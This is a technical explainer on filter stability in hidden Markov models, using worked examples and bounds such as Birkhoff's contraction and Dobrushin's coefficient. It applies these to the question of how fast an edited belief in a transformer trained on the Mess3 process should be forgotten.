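# Filter stability and how fast an edited belief should be forgotten in sequence models

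## Hidden Markov models, belief filters and edited beliefs

A neural network that learns to predict a sequence often has to track something the sequence never shows directly. For example, a source might always be in one of two conditions, A or B, while its visible output gives only partial evidence of which. A network that predicts this source well may carry an estimate such as "A with probability 0.9" in its internal activations. If an experimenter overwrites the activations so that they represent "A with probability 0.1", how long should the edited estimate keep affecting the network's predictions as new output arrives?

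Anyone who knows how the source works can calculate how fast a model should forget an edited belief. A perfect reasoner who started from the wrong estimate would carry it forward, correct it against each new observation, and lose it at a rate that the source determines. A network that loses the estimate at once, or keeps it far longer than this, is not doing correct inference. Probabilists and control engineers have studied this process, called filter stability, since the 1960s because in practice almost nobody knows the right estimate to start from.

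### The model and its filter

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a random process with a hidden state and a visible stream of tokens. The process moves among a fixed set of states, and the chance of each move depends only on the current state. The transition probability T(i,j) is the chance of moving from state i to state j. The emission probability E(j,z) is the chance that the process emits token z on arriving in state j. This section's running example has two states, A and B, and the state switches with probability 0.1 at each step. State A emits token *a* with probability 0.8 and token *b* with probability 0.2, and these probabilities are reversed for state B.

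An observer who knows these numbers but sees only tokens can hold a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the hidden states given the tokens so far. The filter is the rule that updates the belief when a token arrives. It has two steps:

```
predict:    p(j)  = Σ_i b(i) T(i,j)
reweight:   b'(j) = p(j) E(j,z) / Σ_k p(k) E(k,z)
```

The prediction step applies the transition probabilities to the old belief b, because the state may have changed since the last token. The second step uses Bayes' theorem to multiply each state's probability by the chance that this state would have produced the token z, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

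With a belief of 0.9 in A, the prediction step gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If token *a* arrives, reweighting gives 0.82 × 0.8 = 0.656 for A and 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.036 for B, and dividing by the total gives a belief of 0.948 in A. For the same token, the edited belief of 0.1 in A becomes 0.18 after prediction and 0.468 after reweighting and normalizing. The step therefore reduces the gap between the two beliefs from 0.8 to 0.48.

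Each token thus has two easily confused beliefs, the predicted belief before the token (0.82 in the example) and the belief after it, which includes the token as evidence (0.948). A network's activations at a token already reflect that token, so the natural target for an edit there is the belief after it. That belief still has to go through one prediction step before it is updated on the next token. If an experimenter forgets this step, the calculation they compare the network with will be half an update off.

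Work on neural networks usually combines both steps in a set of matrices, one per token. The entry T⁽ᶻ⁾(i,j) is the joint probability of moving from i to j and emitting z, and the update becomes b′ = bT⁽ᶻ⁾ / (bT⁽ᶻ⁾**1**), where b is a row vector and **1** is a column of ones. When the token depends only on the new state, as in the example, T⁽ᶻ⁾(i,j) is T(i,j)E(j,z). The matrix form also covers processes in which the token depends on both the old and new states.

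### Mess3

Most of the relevant experiments use a three-state, three-token HMM named Mess3. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, write its matrices with two parameters, x and α, and the shorthand y = 1 − 2x and β = (1 − α)/2:

```
      T(0)                T(1)                T(2)
 αy   βx   βx        βy   αx   βx        βy   βx   αx
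 αx   βy   βx        βx   αy   βx        βx   βy   αx
 αx   βx   βy        βx   αx   βy        βx   βx   αy
```

Rows are the old state and columns the new one. The state stays the same with probability y and moves to each of the other two with probability x. Each state has its own token, which it emits with probability α, and it emits each of the others with probability β. So x sets how often the hidden state changes, and α sets how much a token reveals about it. At α = 1/3 the tokens carry no information about the state. At x = 1/3 the next state is independent of the present one, so a belief about the present state is useless one step later.

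The setting x = 0.05, α = 0.85 reproduces the matrices in the experiment this section ends with. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) reports that experiment. By symmetry, an observer who has seen no tokens gives each state a probability of one third. A first token of 0 changes the probabilities to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners, and the points that all possible token sequences lead to form a fractal pattern. Mess3 is a good test case because a network is unlikely to reproduce this pattern by accident.

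### Three distances between beliefs

How fast an edit fades depends partly on how one measures the gap between the edited and the unedited belief. Three measures recur.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. With two states, it is the absolute difference in the probability of A. Some of the mathematical literature leaves out the factor of one half, so its figures are twice as large.

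Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) ln(p(i)/q(i)), is the average extra surprise from expecting q when p is right. Its unit here is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. KL is not symmetric. For example, if two beliefs over the same two states give the first state probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, KL from the 0.9 belief to the 0.5 belief is 0.37 nats, and KL in the other direction is 0.51 nats.

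The Hilbert metric compares two beliefs p and q by dividing the largest ratio p(i)/q(i) across states by the smallest and taking the logarithm of the result. With two states, this is the absolute difference between the beliefs' log-odds, where the log-odds of p are ln(p(1)/(1 − p(1))).

| Two beliefs in A | Total variation | KL, first to second | Hilbert metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 4.39 |
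| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 and 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 2.31 |

The last two rows show how much the measures can differ. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 hardly changes any prediction, and the total variation is tiny. But the odds rise from 99:1 to 999:1, which is a bigger move in the Hilbert metric than the one from 0.9 to 0.5. If one belief gives a state zero probability and the other doesn't, the Hilbert distance between them is infinite.

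The Hilbert metric is very sensitive, but it is useful because reweighting by Bayes' theorem does not change it. Reweighting multiplies both beliefs by the same emission probabilities, which cancel in the ratios. In the running example, the Hilbert distance falls from 4.39 to 3.03 at the prediction step and stays at 3.03 when the token arrives. Total variation, by contrast, can grow after an observation. Predicted beliefs of 0.85 and 0.75 are 0.10 apart, and after a token *b* they are 0.16 apart. The Hilbert metric also bounds total variation, which is at most the Hilbert distance divided by ln 3 (when total variation is defined with the factor of one half), so an edit that fades in the Hilbert metric must also fade in total variation.

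### Filter stability

A filter is stable if running it on the same tokens from different initial beliefs produces beliefs that converge as tokens accumulate. Atar (2009), in *Exponential decay rate of the filter's dependence on the initial distribution*, considers the practical case where the transition law is known but the initial distribution is not, and asks when a filter started from an arbitrary distribution loses no accuracy in the long run.

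Editing a belief mid-sequence poses the same problem as starting from a wrong prior. The filter computes its next belief from only its current belief and the next token, and the future of the process depends on its past only through the current hidden state. We can therefore treat the moment of the edit as the start of the sequence. The unedited belief is then the correct prior, because it is the true distribution of the state given the tokens so far, and the edited belief is a wrong prior. Any theorem about wrong priors applies to edits without change.

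The translation requires two conditions. First, the edited belief should not give probability zero to a state that the unedited belief allows. Chigansky (2006), in *Stability of Nonlinear Filters*, requires this of any starting distribution, because otherwise a token may arrive that has probability zero under the filter, and the reweighting step would then divide by zero. Second, the later tokens must come from the real process. If the network generates its own continuation after the edit, the tokens will tend to agree with the edited belief, so we would no longer be comparing two filters on the same observations from the real process.

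The extra prediction loss caused by an edited belief can be bounded without calculating rates. Kim (2022), in *Duality for Nonlinear Filtering*, reports a result by Clark, Ocone and Coumarbatch that splits the KL divergence between the correct and the wrong prior into three nonnegative parts. One part is the expected divergence between the two filters' current beliefs. Another is the divergence between the probabilities that the two priors assign to the tokens seen so far, which equals the expected total extra prediction loss of the filter that started with the wrong prior. An edit from 0.9 to 0.1 therefore adds at most 1.76 nats to the expected prediction loss of a filter that updates correctly, summed over all later tokens. The result also implies that the expected KL gap between the beliefs never grows, although a particular token can widen it. It does not establish whether the gap shrinks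 to zero.

*Discrete time nonlinear filters with informative observations are stable* (2008) distinguishes two reasons why a filter might forget its start. The hidden state may itself stop depending on where it began, in which case one would expect the filter to do the same. Or the observations may be informative enough to override any starting belief, whatever the hidden state does. Both effects occur in the running example, where the switching of the hidden state shrank the total-variation gap from 0.8 to 0.64 and the token then reduced it to 0.48. Later sections cover how the two combine into a long-run rate.

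In 1961 Kalman and Bucy proved the first stability theorem as part of their original work on the Kalman-Bucy filter. It covers the special case in which the hidden state evolves linearly and all noise is Gaussian. For general filters, Kim treats a 1996 paper by Ocone and Pardoux as the pioneering contribution. They argued that if the hidden process settles into a steady state, a filter with the wrong start converges to the correct one. Their result on nonlinear filters relied on a 1971 theorem by Kunita, and in 2004 Baxendale and colleagues found a gap in Kunita's proof that leaves the same gap in that result. Their method also gave no speed of convergence outside particular cases such as the Kalman filter. Delyon and Zeitouni had meanwhile suggested studying when the error decays exponentially, and Atar and Zeitouni (1997), in *Exponential stability for nonlinear filtering*, supplied general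 bounds on the rate. They treated each update as a positive linear map followed by normalisation and measured, in the Hilbert metric, how much the map pulls beliefs together. That approach does not depend on Kunita's theorem, and it is the one to use for finite models such as Mess3.

### Transformers, probes and decoded beliefs

The filter runs in a loop, computing each new belief from the previous one. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, has no such loop within a pass over its input. It processes all positions of a sequence in parallel, through a stack of layers. At each position it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, a map turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

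Each layer has an attention component and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. In the notation of Piotrowski and colleagues, a single attention head adds Σ A(d,s) v(s) to the residual stream at position d, where the sum runs over positions s up to and including d, and v(s) is a linear function of the residual stream at s. The head computes the weights A(d,s) by comparing the vectors at the two positions. The weights are never negative and add up to one. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

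This wiring limits how an edit can spread. For example, a change to the residual stream at position t after layer 2 can reach position t + 1 only through attention in layer 3 or above. A change after the last layer affects only the prediction at position t. A filter also discards earlier tokens once it has a belief, while attention at position t + 1 can still read all of them and compute a belief from scratch.

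Researchers fit a linear probe to test whether activations contain a belief. They run the network on many sequences, record the activation vector a at each position, calculate the correct belief b with the filter, and use least squares to find the matrix W and offset c that bring Wa + c closest to b. Shai and colleagues did this with small four-layer transformers that had one attention head per layer, a 64-dimensional residual stream and a context of ten tokens. After training on Mess3, the transformers' final residual stream contained a flat two-dimensional region in which the fractal of correct beliefs appeared, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It was still present when they fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, but it collapsed to a point when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

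These controls make it hard to dismiss the decoded belief as an artefact of the probe, but they do not show what the network does with it. In Mess3, the belief and the next-token prediction carry the same information. With x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, the probability of each token is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the state that favours it. A network that predicts well must therefore encode the belief near its output, and a probe on the last layer might be decoding only the next-token prediction.

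Shai and colleagues partly addressed this worry with a second process, RRXOR, which emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The probe failed to recover the beliefs from the final layer alone but succeeded when given all layers together. Distances between the decoded beliefs tracked distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95) much better than they tracked differences in next-token prediction (R² = 0.31), so the activations held more information than next-token prediction required.

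Even so, probing cannot show whether a network updates its belief or recomputes it. One transformer might take the belief at position t and revise it at t + 1, while another might go back to the raw tokens at every position and never use its earlier result. If both are accurate, their probe readings are identical on every sequence. The readings differ only when someone overwrites the belief at position t. The first network should then carry the new value forward and lose it gradually, while the second should show no trace of it at t + 1. Shai and colleagues state that they did not directly test whether their networks perform Bayesian updating, and the causal tests that have followed require an edit that the network uses as a belief.

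## Calculating the path an edited belief should follow

An experimenter can calculate what a correct updater would do after an edit by running the exact filter twice on the same later tokens, once from the unedited belief and once from the edited one. McDonald and Yüksel (2018) use this setup to study filter stability in *Converse Results on Filter Stability Criteria and Stochastic Non-Linear Observability*. *Duality Theory for Filter Stability in Hidden Markov Models* (2026) uses it for processes with finitely many states and tokens, such as Mess3.

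### Running two filters

The calculation has four steps.

1. Take a token sequence from the process and run the exact filter up to the position of the edit. This gives the unedited belief.
2. Choose the edited belief.
3. Update both beliefs on each later token, with the usual prediction and reweighting.
4. At each position, turn both beliefs b into next-token probabilities:

```
P(next token = z | b) = Σ_i Σ_j b(i) T(i,j) E(j,z)
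```

Experimenters already use step 4 to score edits. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, edit a Mess3 transformer towards each of 496 target beliefs and compare its next-token distribution with the one the target belief implies. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) makes a similar comparison after edits at the last position of a sequence. Both papers compare only next-token distributions, so they do not test whether the network carries the edited belief forward. Step 3 extends the comparison to later tokens.

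The unedited path matters as much as the edited one. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports how well, after an edit, the output of the language model Qwen3.5-9B matches both the injected belief and the belief implied by the model's real history. Both beliefs change as more tokens arrive, so the target becomes the injected belief updated on those tokens.

The timing convention has to match the process. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026), an edit represents the state about to emit the next token, so the right target is that state's row of emission probabilities, with no transition first. Step 4 instead starts with a transition. In the example below, confusing the two conventions changes the edited prediction for the next token from 0.69 to 0.74.

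The calculation takes little compute because one matrix product works for every edit at a given position. For later tokens z₁ to zₙ, both filters multiply their starting belief by the same product, T⁽ᶻ¹⁾⋯T⁽ᶻⁿ⁾. The entries of the resulting vector add up to the probability of the whole token sequence under that starting belief, and dividing by this total gives the final belief.

### A worked example

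In this example, a process switches between two states, 1 and 2, with probability 0.1 at each step. Each state emits the token with its own number with probability 0.8 and the other token with probability 0.2. The unedited belief in state 1 is 0.2, the experimenter changes it to 0.9, and the next three tokens are 1, 1 and 2.

The prediction step turns a belief b in state 1 into 0.1 + 0.8b, so 0.2 becomes 0.26 and 0.9 becomes 0.82. Token 1 then reweights the unedited belief to 0.208 / (0.208 + 0.148) = 0.584 and the edited belief to 0.656 / (0.656 + 0.036) = 0.948. Repeating the update gives the full paths:

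| Position | Unedited belief in 1 | Edited belief in 1 | Log-odds gap | Total-variation gap | Probability that the next token is 1, unedited and edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the edit | 0.200 | 0.900 | 3.58 | 0.70 | 0.356, 0.692 |
| After token 1 | 0.584 | 0.948 | 2.56 | 0.36 | 0.540, 0.715 |
| After token 1 | 0.840 | 0.960 | 1.53 | 0.12 | 0.663, 0.721 |
| After token 2 | 0.458 | 0.622 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.480, 0.559 |

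The edited belief rises at first, because the tokens support it, instead of drifting back towards 0.2. The gap between the edited and unedited beliefs closes mainly because the unedited belief catches up. An experimenter who watched only the edited run for a return to the old value would see no forgetting during the first two tokens.

The log-odds gap shrinks only at the prediction step. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* that with switching probability q, this step multiplies the gap by at most 1 − 2q, which is 0.8 here, and that the factor is largest at even odds. The factors in the example, 0.72, 0.60 and 0.44, are lower because switching shrinks the gap more when beliefs are confident. The predicted probability of state 1 cannot exceed 0.9, however high it was before the step.

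At the third token, the total-variation gap rises from 0.12 to 0.16 even though the log-odds gap more than halves, because a given difference in log-odds makes a larger difference in probability near 0.5 than near 0 or 1. After two 1s, both beliefs strongly favor state 1, and each unit of log-odds gap accounts for only about 0.08 of probability. The third token is a 2, which is evidence against state 1 and moves the beliefs to either side of 0.5, where each unit accounts for almost 0.25. A third 1 would have cut the total-variation gap to 0.03. Averaged over the two possible tokens, weighted by the unedited filter's probabilities, the gap would have fallen to 0.08.

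Wen and colleagues give an extreme example of this mismatch. They compare the exact switching step with an approximate one and find an input at which, as switching becomes rarer, the difference in log-odds grows without limit while the KL divergence between the resulting beliefs goes to zero. Both beliefs put nearly all their probability on the same state, so their probabilities barely differ. An experimenter should therefore calculate the expected path in the measure they plan to report.

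The two-filter calculation predicts the gap after each token as well as the overall rate of decay. If a network instead multiplied the log-odds gap by 0.57 at every token, its gaps would be 3.58, 2.05, 1.17 and 0.67, which match the correct path at the start and end but not at the two steps between. The correct path also depends on which tokens arrive. If they are 2, 2 and 2, the log-odds gaps are 3.58, 2.56, 1.73 and 0.86, and the total-variation gaps are 0.70, 0.45, 0.17 and 0.05. Compared with the sequence in the table, the final gap is larger in log-odds but smaller in total variation. A network that had only learned to let edits fade at a typical speed would not reproduce these differences.

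### Two limits that need no rate

The long-run rate of forgetting takes more work to calculate, but *Relative Entropy and Error Bounds for Filtering of Markov Processes* (Clark, Ocone and Coumarbatch, 1999) gives two bounds that don't require it. Both have short proofs for a finite process, and both apply to averages over tokens that the process generates under the unedited belief. At each token, the edited filter's expected extra prediction loss equals the KL divergence from the unedited to the edited next-token distribution.

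Call the unedited belief u and the edited belief v. Imagine two copies of the process that differ only in how they draw the hidden state at the moment of the edit, one from u and the other from v. For each copy, record the old state, the new state and the next token. Both copies move and emit by the same rules, so the KL divergence between the two joint distributions is exactly KL(u‖v). Leaving out the old state cannot increase it. The chain rule then splits what remains into a part for the token and a part for the new state given the token:

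```
KL(u‖v)  ≥  cost of the next token  +  expected KL(u′‖v′)
```

Here u′ and v′ are the beliefs after the token. Neither term on the right can be negative, so dropping the cost shows that the expected KL divergence from the unedited to the edited belief never increases. Applying the inequality at every later token and adding up the results shows that the total expected cost cannot exceed KL(u‖v), however long the sequence.

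In the example, KL(u‖v) is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.363 nats. The first prediction step removes 0.615 nats because the state may have switched, so the old state matters less. The first token removes another 0.238 nats on average, leaving an expected 0.509 nats. The table continues the calculation over all possible token sequences.

| Tokens since the edit | Expected KL between beliefs (nats) | Expected cost of the next token (nats) |
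|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.363 | 0.238 |
| 1 | 0.509 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.066 | 0.011 |

The edit adds 0.37 nats of loss over the first four tokens. The limit also applies from any later position, so the loss added after the third token is at most 0.066 nats, and the total over the edit's lifetime is between 0.37 and 0.42 nats. This total is less than a third of the original limit because switching removes most of the initial divergence before any token can expose the error.

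In other processes, such as the exclusive-or process RRXOR, the added loss can reach the full limit. Suppose the first bit was 0 and the filter gives this probability 1, and an edit changes the belief to a probability of 0.9 that the bit was 1. The KL divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The second bit is random under either belief, so the edit adds no loss on the next token, and an experimenter who checked only that token would find no effect. The unedited filter then predicts the exclusive-or with certainty, while the edited filter gives the correct value a probability of 0.1, which adds the full 2.30 nats of loss. The added loss can therefore rise from one token to the next, even though the expected KL between beliefs cannot.

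Kim, Taghvaei and Mehta (2024), in *Divergence metrics in the study of Markov and hidden Markov processes*, derive the equivalent result for a process in continuous time with white observation noise. The expected KL falls through two terms, one from the hidden dynamics and one equal to half the expected squared difference between the two filters' predictions of the observed signal. They also point out that other divergences need not fall. The chi-squared divergence, for example, has an observation term that can take either sign. The direction of KL also matters, because the proof does not guarantee that the expected KL(v‖u) falls when the tokens come from u.

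Neither limit requires the hidden state to change quickly, or at all. *Phase Transitions in Nonlinear Filtering* (2014) uses the same chain-rule argument to show that, in any model, knowing the initial hidden state can improve next-token predictions by no more than that state's entropy in total. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, 2016) bounds the information that an HMM's past carries about its future by the logarithm of the number of states, regardless of mixing time. So replacing any belief over k states with a uniform one adds at most ln k nats to the total prediction loss, or 1.10 nats in Mess3. For a stationary process, *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (2024) also proves a per-token limit of (ln k)/n nats on how much knowing the hidden state n tokens back improves the next prediction on average.

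Even so, the belief gap may persist. If two states produce the same distribution of future tokens, moving probability between them doesn't change the predictions, and no token can correct the move. The limit is also infinite if the edit gives zero probability to a state that the unedited belief allows.

Both limits apply to averages, and individual sequences can behave quite differently. For tokens 1, 1 and 2, the edited filter predicts better than the unedited one by a total of 0.76 nats, because the first two tokens agree with the edit. For 2, 2 and 2, it predicts worse by 1.23 nats. The edited belief gives every state at least one eighth of its unedited probability, so it also gives every token sequence at least one eighth of its unedited probability. The total extra loss on any sequence is therefore at most ln 8, or 2.08 nats.

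An experimenter can estimate the average loss from these realized losses or from the exact KL divergence between the two predictions at each token. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) explain in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* that the KL at each step is the predictable part of the growth in the log-likelihood ratio. The rest of the growth is noise that averages to zero, so when exact filters are available, it makes sense to average the KL values instead of the realized losses.

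### Which tokens should follow the edit

The simplest choice is to keep the rest of the original sequence, which follows the distribution that both limits assume. To get more continuations from the same distribution, an experimenter can draw a hidden state from the unedited belief and simulate the process from that state.

Selecting sequences by their real hidden state breaks this assumption. Someone who simulated the data knows that state and might, for instance, keep only the sequences in which it was 1 at the edit. In the worked example, the edit would then move the belief towards the truth and improve the prediction of the first token by an expected 0.30 nats. Among sequences in which the state was 2, it would make the prediction worse by an expected 0.37 nats. Weighting the two groups correctly, by 0.2 and 0.8 respectively, gives the correct figure, an expected worsening of 0.24 nats.

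A second option is to sample tokens as if the edit were true, by drawing the hidden state from the edited belief. The two filters then swap roles, so KL(v‖u), which starts at 1.15 nats in the example, is now the quantity that cannot rise on average, and the unedited filter now predicts the tokens less well on average. A network that has adopted the edited belief generates roughly this kind of continuation.

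Such tokens make persistence hard to judge. Three 1s in a row have a probability of 0.36 under the edited belief and 0.13 under the unedited one. After these tokens, even the unedited belief in state 1 rises to 0.93. A network that completely ignored the edit would therefore hold a belief close to the injected 0.9. An experimenter who compared that belief only with the injected value would conclude that the edit had persisted. The experimenter can avoid this mistake by feeding the same tokens to an unedited copy of the network and comparing the two beliefs.

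Whether the two filters eventually converge often depends less on where the tokens come from. For a class of processes with real-valued states, *Discrete time nonlinear filters with informative observations are stable* proves that filters started from any two beliefs converge, even when the observations come from a process started from a third distribution.

The experimenter can also fix the tokens in advance. The exact paths still hold for any sequence the process can produce, as does the factor of at most 0.8 for log-odds in the two-state example. The limits on averages do not apply to a hand-picked sequence. Fixed tokens are useful for testing a distinctive prediction, such as the rise in total variation after 1, 1, 2. But a very unlikely sequence may be unlike anything in the network's training data, and the network could then make errors unrelated to the edit.

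It is possible to run every short continuation. Emneby and colleagues fit their probes on all Mess3 sequences of one to eight tokens, weighting each by its probability. The same approach works after an edit, where there are 6,561 possible continuations of eight tokens. Weighting each continuation's results by its probability under the unedited belief gives the averages for true tokens without sampling error. Using its probability under the edited belief instead gives the averages for tokens sampled as if the edit were true.

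## How much forgetting the mixing of the hidden chain guarantees

The limits in the previous section cap the average loss from an edit, but they don't show whether the belief gap ever closes. A theorem Garrett Birkhoff proved in 1957 answers this question for Mess3 and many other processes. If the hidden state can move from any state to any other in a single step, the gap shrinks at least geometrically on every token sequence. The theorem also gives the slowest possible rate of shrinkage, which is easy to mistake for the rate to expect.

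### Birkhoff's contraction

Reweighting by a token leaves the Hilbert distance between two beliefs unchanged, so any guaranteed shrinkage has to come from the prediction step. To see where it comes from, let p be the edited belief and q the unedited one, and let m and M be the smallest and largest values of p(i)/q(i) across the states. The Hilbert distance H is then ln(M/m). The vectors u = p − mq and w = Mq − p have no negative entries, and both beliefs are combinations of them:

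```
q = (u + w) / (M − m)        p = (M u + m w) / (M − m)
```

The prediction step multiplies everything by the transition matrix T. Writing u′ = uT and w′ = wT, the ratio of the two predicted beliefs in state j is

```
(M u′(j) + m w′(j)) / (u′(j) + w′(j))
```

This is a weighted average of M and m. If every entry of T is positive, then u′ and w′ are positive in every state, so the average lies strictly between m and M. The ratios therefore span a narrower range after the step than before.

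How much narrower depends on how different the rows of T are, because every predicted belief is a mixture of those rows. Let Δ be the Hilbert distance between the two rows that are furthest apart. Birkhoff's theorem is that the prediction step multiplies H by at most

```
τ = tanh(Δ/4) = (r − 1) / (r + 1),   where r = exp(Δ/2)
```

The next token leaves the new distance alone, the next prediction step multiplies it by at most τ again, and after n tokens the distance is at most τⁿ times what it was at the edit. Nothing in the argument depends on which tokens arrive or where they come from. The guarantee therefore also covers hand-picked sequences and text that the network generates itself. As Atar points out, a chain whose transition probabilities are all positive has a filter that forgets exponentially, whatever the emission probabilities. (If a token depends on the old state as well as the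 new one, the update no longer splits into these two steps, and each token matrix T⁽ᶻ⁾ needs its own coefficient.)

In the two-state example, the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are ln 81 apart, so r is 9 and τ is 0.8, the same limit that Wen and colleagues proved for that chain. For Mess3, two rows such as (y, x, x) and (x, y, x) give r = y/x, and therefore

```
τ = (y − x) / (y + x) = (1 − 3x) / (1 − x)
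```

With x = 0.05, this is 17/19, or about 0.895.

*Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (Cohen and Fausti, 2023) proves a stronger version of Birkhoff's theorem, in which tanh(H/4) also shrinks by at least the factor τ at each step. This makes the limit much tighter for large gaps but makes almost no difference for small ones. In the previous section's example, where an edit moved the belief from 0.2 to 0.9, H starts at 3.58. After one token, Birkhoff's theorem limits it to 2.87 and the stronger version limits it to 2.60, while the true value is 2.56.

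Because tanh(H/4) never exceeds 1, even when H is infinite, the stronger version covers edits to complete certainty. Such an edit gives some states zero probability, but one prediction step with a positive T makes every state possible again. Cohen and Fausti also prove that total variation is at most tanh(H/4), which is the best possible bound of this kind and improves on H/ln 3. Together these results imply that n tokens after any edit, the total-variation gap is at most τⁿ.

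This rule guarantees little over short sequences. It needs 21 tokens to guarantee a gap below 0.01 in the two-state chain, and 42 in Mess3. In the ten-token context that Shai and colleagues used, it guarantees only that the gap from an edit at the first position is at most 0.37 at the last position, nine tokens later.

### Why the coefficient can exceed the mixing rate

The mixing rate of a chain is the factor by which the influence of its starting state shrinks each step when nobody observes any tokens. In the two-state chain this factor is 0.8, the same as Birkhoff's coefficient. In Mess3 it is 1 − 3x, or 0.85, while the coefficient is 0.895, so the theorem does not guarantee that an edit to a Mess3 belief fades at least as fast as the chain mixes.

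The two numbers differ because the prediction step shrinks the gap by different amounts at different beliefs. Without tokens, the Mess3 belief settles at one third for each state, where the step multiplies small gaps by 0.85. The step shrinks gaps least, multiplying them by 0.895, at a belief that rules out one state and gives the other two equal probability. Birkhoff's coefficient has to cover this belief because tokens might push the filter towards it.

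The mixing rate and Birkhoff's coefficient differ in chains with uneven switching. Suppose a two-state chain leaves state 1 with probability 0.01 and state 2 with probability 0.3. Its mixing rate is 0.69. Without new tokens, its belief in state 1 settles at 0.97, where the prediction step also multiplies small gaps by 0.69. At a belief of 0.82, the factor is 0.88, which is Birkhoff's coefficient for this chain. A run of tokens that held the belief near 0.82 would therefore preserve an edit for much longer than the mixing rate suggests. In the symmetric chain, the mixing rate equals Birkhoff's coefficient because the belief settles at 0.5, where the step shrinks gaps least.

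Treating several updates as one can tighten the guarantee, as Atar and Zeitouni do in their general theorem. In Mess3 with x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, two prediction steps with a token between them have a joint coefficient of 0.753, which by symmetry is the same for all three tokens. This is 0.868 per token, compared with 0.895 when each step is treated separately. The guarantee improves because each prediction step returns a probability of at least 0.05 to the state that the belief had ruled out, so the filter cannot stay at the worst belief. Longer blocks can tighten the guarantee further, but it is still set by the worst possible token sequence. The average over typical sequences determines the actual rate and needs a different calculation.

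### A bound that includes the emissions

Birkhoff's coefficient doesn't account for the information in the tokens. In *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*, McDonald and Yüksel (2019) derive a guarantee that uses both the transitions and the emissions, and state it directly in total variation.

Their measure is the Dobrushin coefficient δ of a matrix of probabilities. To calculate it, take two rows, add up the smaller of the two entries in each column, and repeat for every pair of rows. The smallest total is δ. It measures overlap, so it is 1 when all rows are identical and 0 when some pair of rows has nothing in common. (Some authors use the same name for one minus this number.) The guarantee is that

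```
expected gap after the next token  ≤  (1 − δ(T)) (2 − δ(E)) × expected gap now
```

where T holds the transition probabilities and E the emission probabilities. The expectation is over tokens from the real process, and the edited belief must not rule out a state that the unedited belief allows. For a wrong prior that has not yet met its first token, the paper's formula has one more factor of 2 − δ(E). An edited belief that already includes its token doesn't need it.

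A prediction step preserves at most a fraction 1 − δ(T) of the total-variation gap between two beliefs. The bound also includes the factor 2 − δ(E) because Bayes' theorem can widen the gap, even on average. In the paper's example, the beliefs (0.05, 0.65, 0.30) and (0.20, 0.65, 0.15) are 0.15 apart before a token, and their expected distance afterwards is 0.186. This is an increase of 24%, whereas the bound allows an increase of 80% because the example's emission matrix has δ(E) = 0.2.

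If the product of the two factors is below 1, the filter forgets exponentially. For Mess3 with x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, any two rows of T overlap by 0.15 and any two rows of E by 0.225. The product is 0.85 × 1.775, or about 1.51, so the bound allows the gap to grow by about half at every token. In the two-state example, the product is 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28. Birkhoff's theorem guarantees that the gap shrinks geometrically in both cases, so a product above 1 is not a sign of slow forgetting.

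The bound is loosest for informative tokens. With x still at 0.05, the Mess3 product falls below 1 only if α is less than about 0.45, close to the one third at which tokens reveal nothing. McDonald and Yüksel explain why with the extreme case in which each token identifies the hidden state. The two beliefs then agree after one token, but δ(E) is 0, so the bound still allows the reweighting step to double the gap. Their proof splits the difference between the two updated beliefs into parts and bounds each separately, so it ignores the cancellation between them.

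On the other hand, the Dobrushin bound works for some chains that Birkhoff's coefficient cannot handle. McDonald and Yüksel give this transition matrix as one that fails the usual positivity condition:

```
0      0.25   0.75
0.25   0.25   0.50
0      0.10   0.90
```

Only state 2 can move to state 1, so some rows of the transition matrix are infinitely far apart in the Hilbert metric and Birkhoff's coefficient is 1. But every pair of rows overlaps by at least 0.6, so δ(T) is at least 0.6 and the product is at most 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The product is below 1 for any emissions whenever δ(T) exceeds one half, which is true of Mess3 when x is greater than one sixth.

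In *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026) use the M-th power of the same product to bound the average error of a predictor that sees only the last M tokens. They remark that faster convergence requires both δ(T) and δ(E) to be near 1. This is true of the bound but not of filters in general. If each token identifies the state, δ(E) is 0 and the filter forgets at once. At the standard Mess3 setting, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1 for every window length, and total variation is never more than 1.

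### When some transitions are impossible

Many processes have transitions with zero probability, and Birkhoff's coefficient for a single update is then usually 1. Grouping updates into blocks of r still guarantees forgetting if every state can emit every token and the chain can get from every state to every state in exactly r steps. Multiplying by positive emission probabilities never turns a positive entry into a zero, so the product of any r token matrices has only positive entries and shrinks the gap. With finitely many tokens there are finitely many such products, so the largest of their coefficients is below 1.

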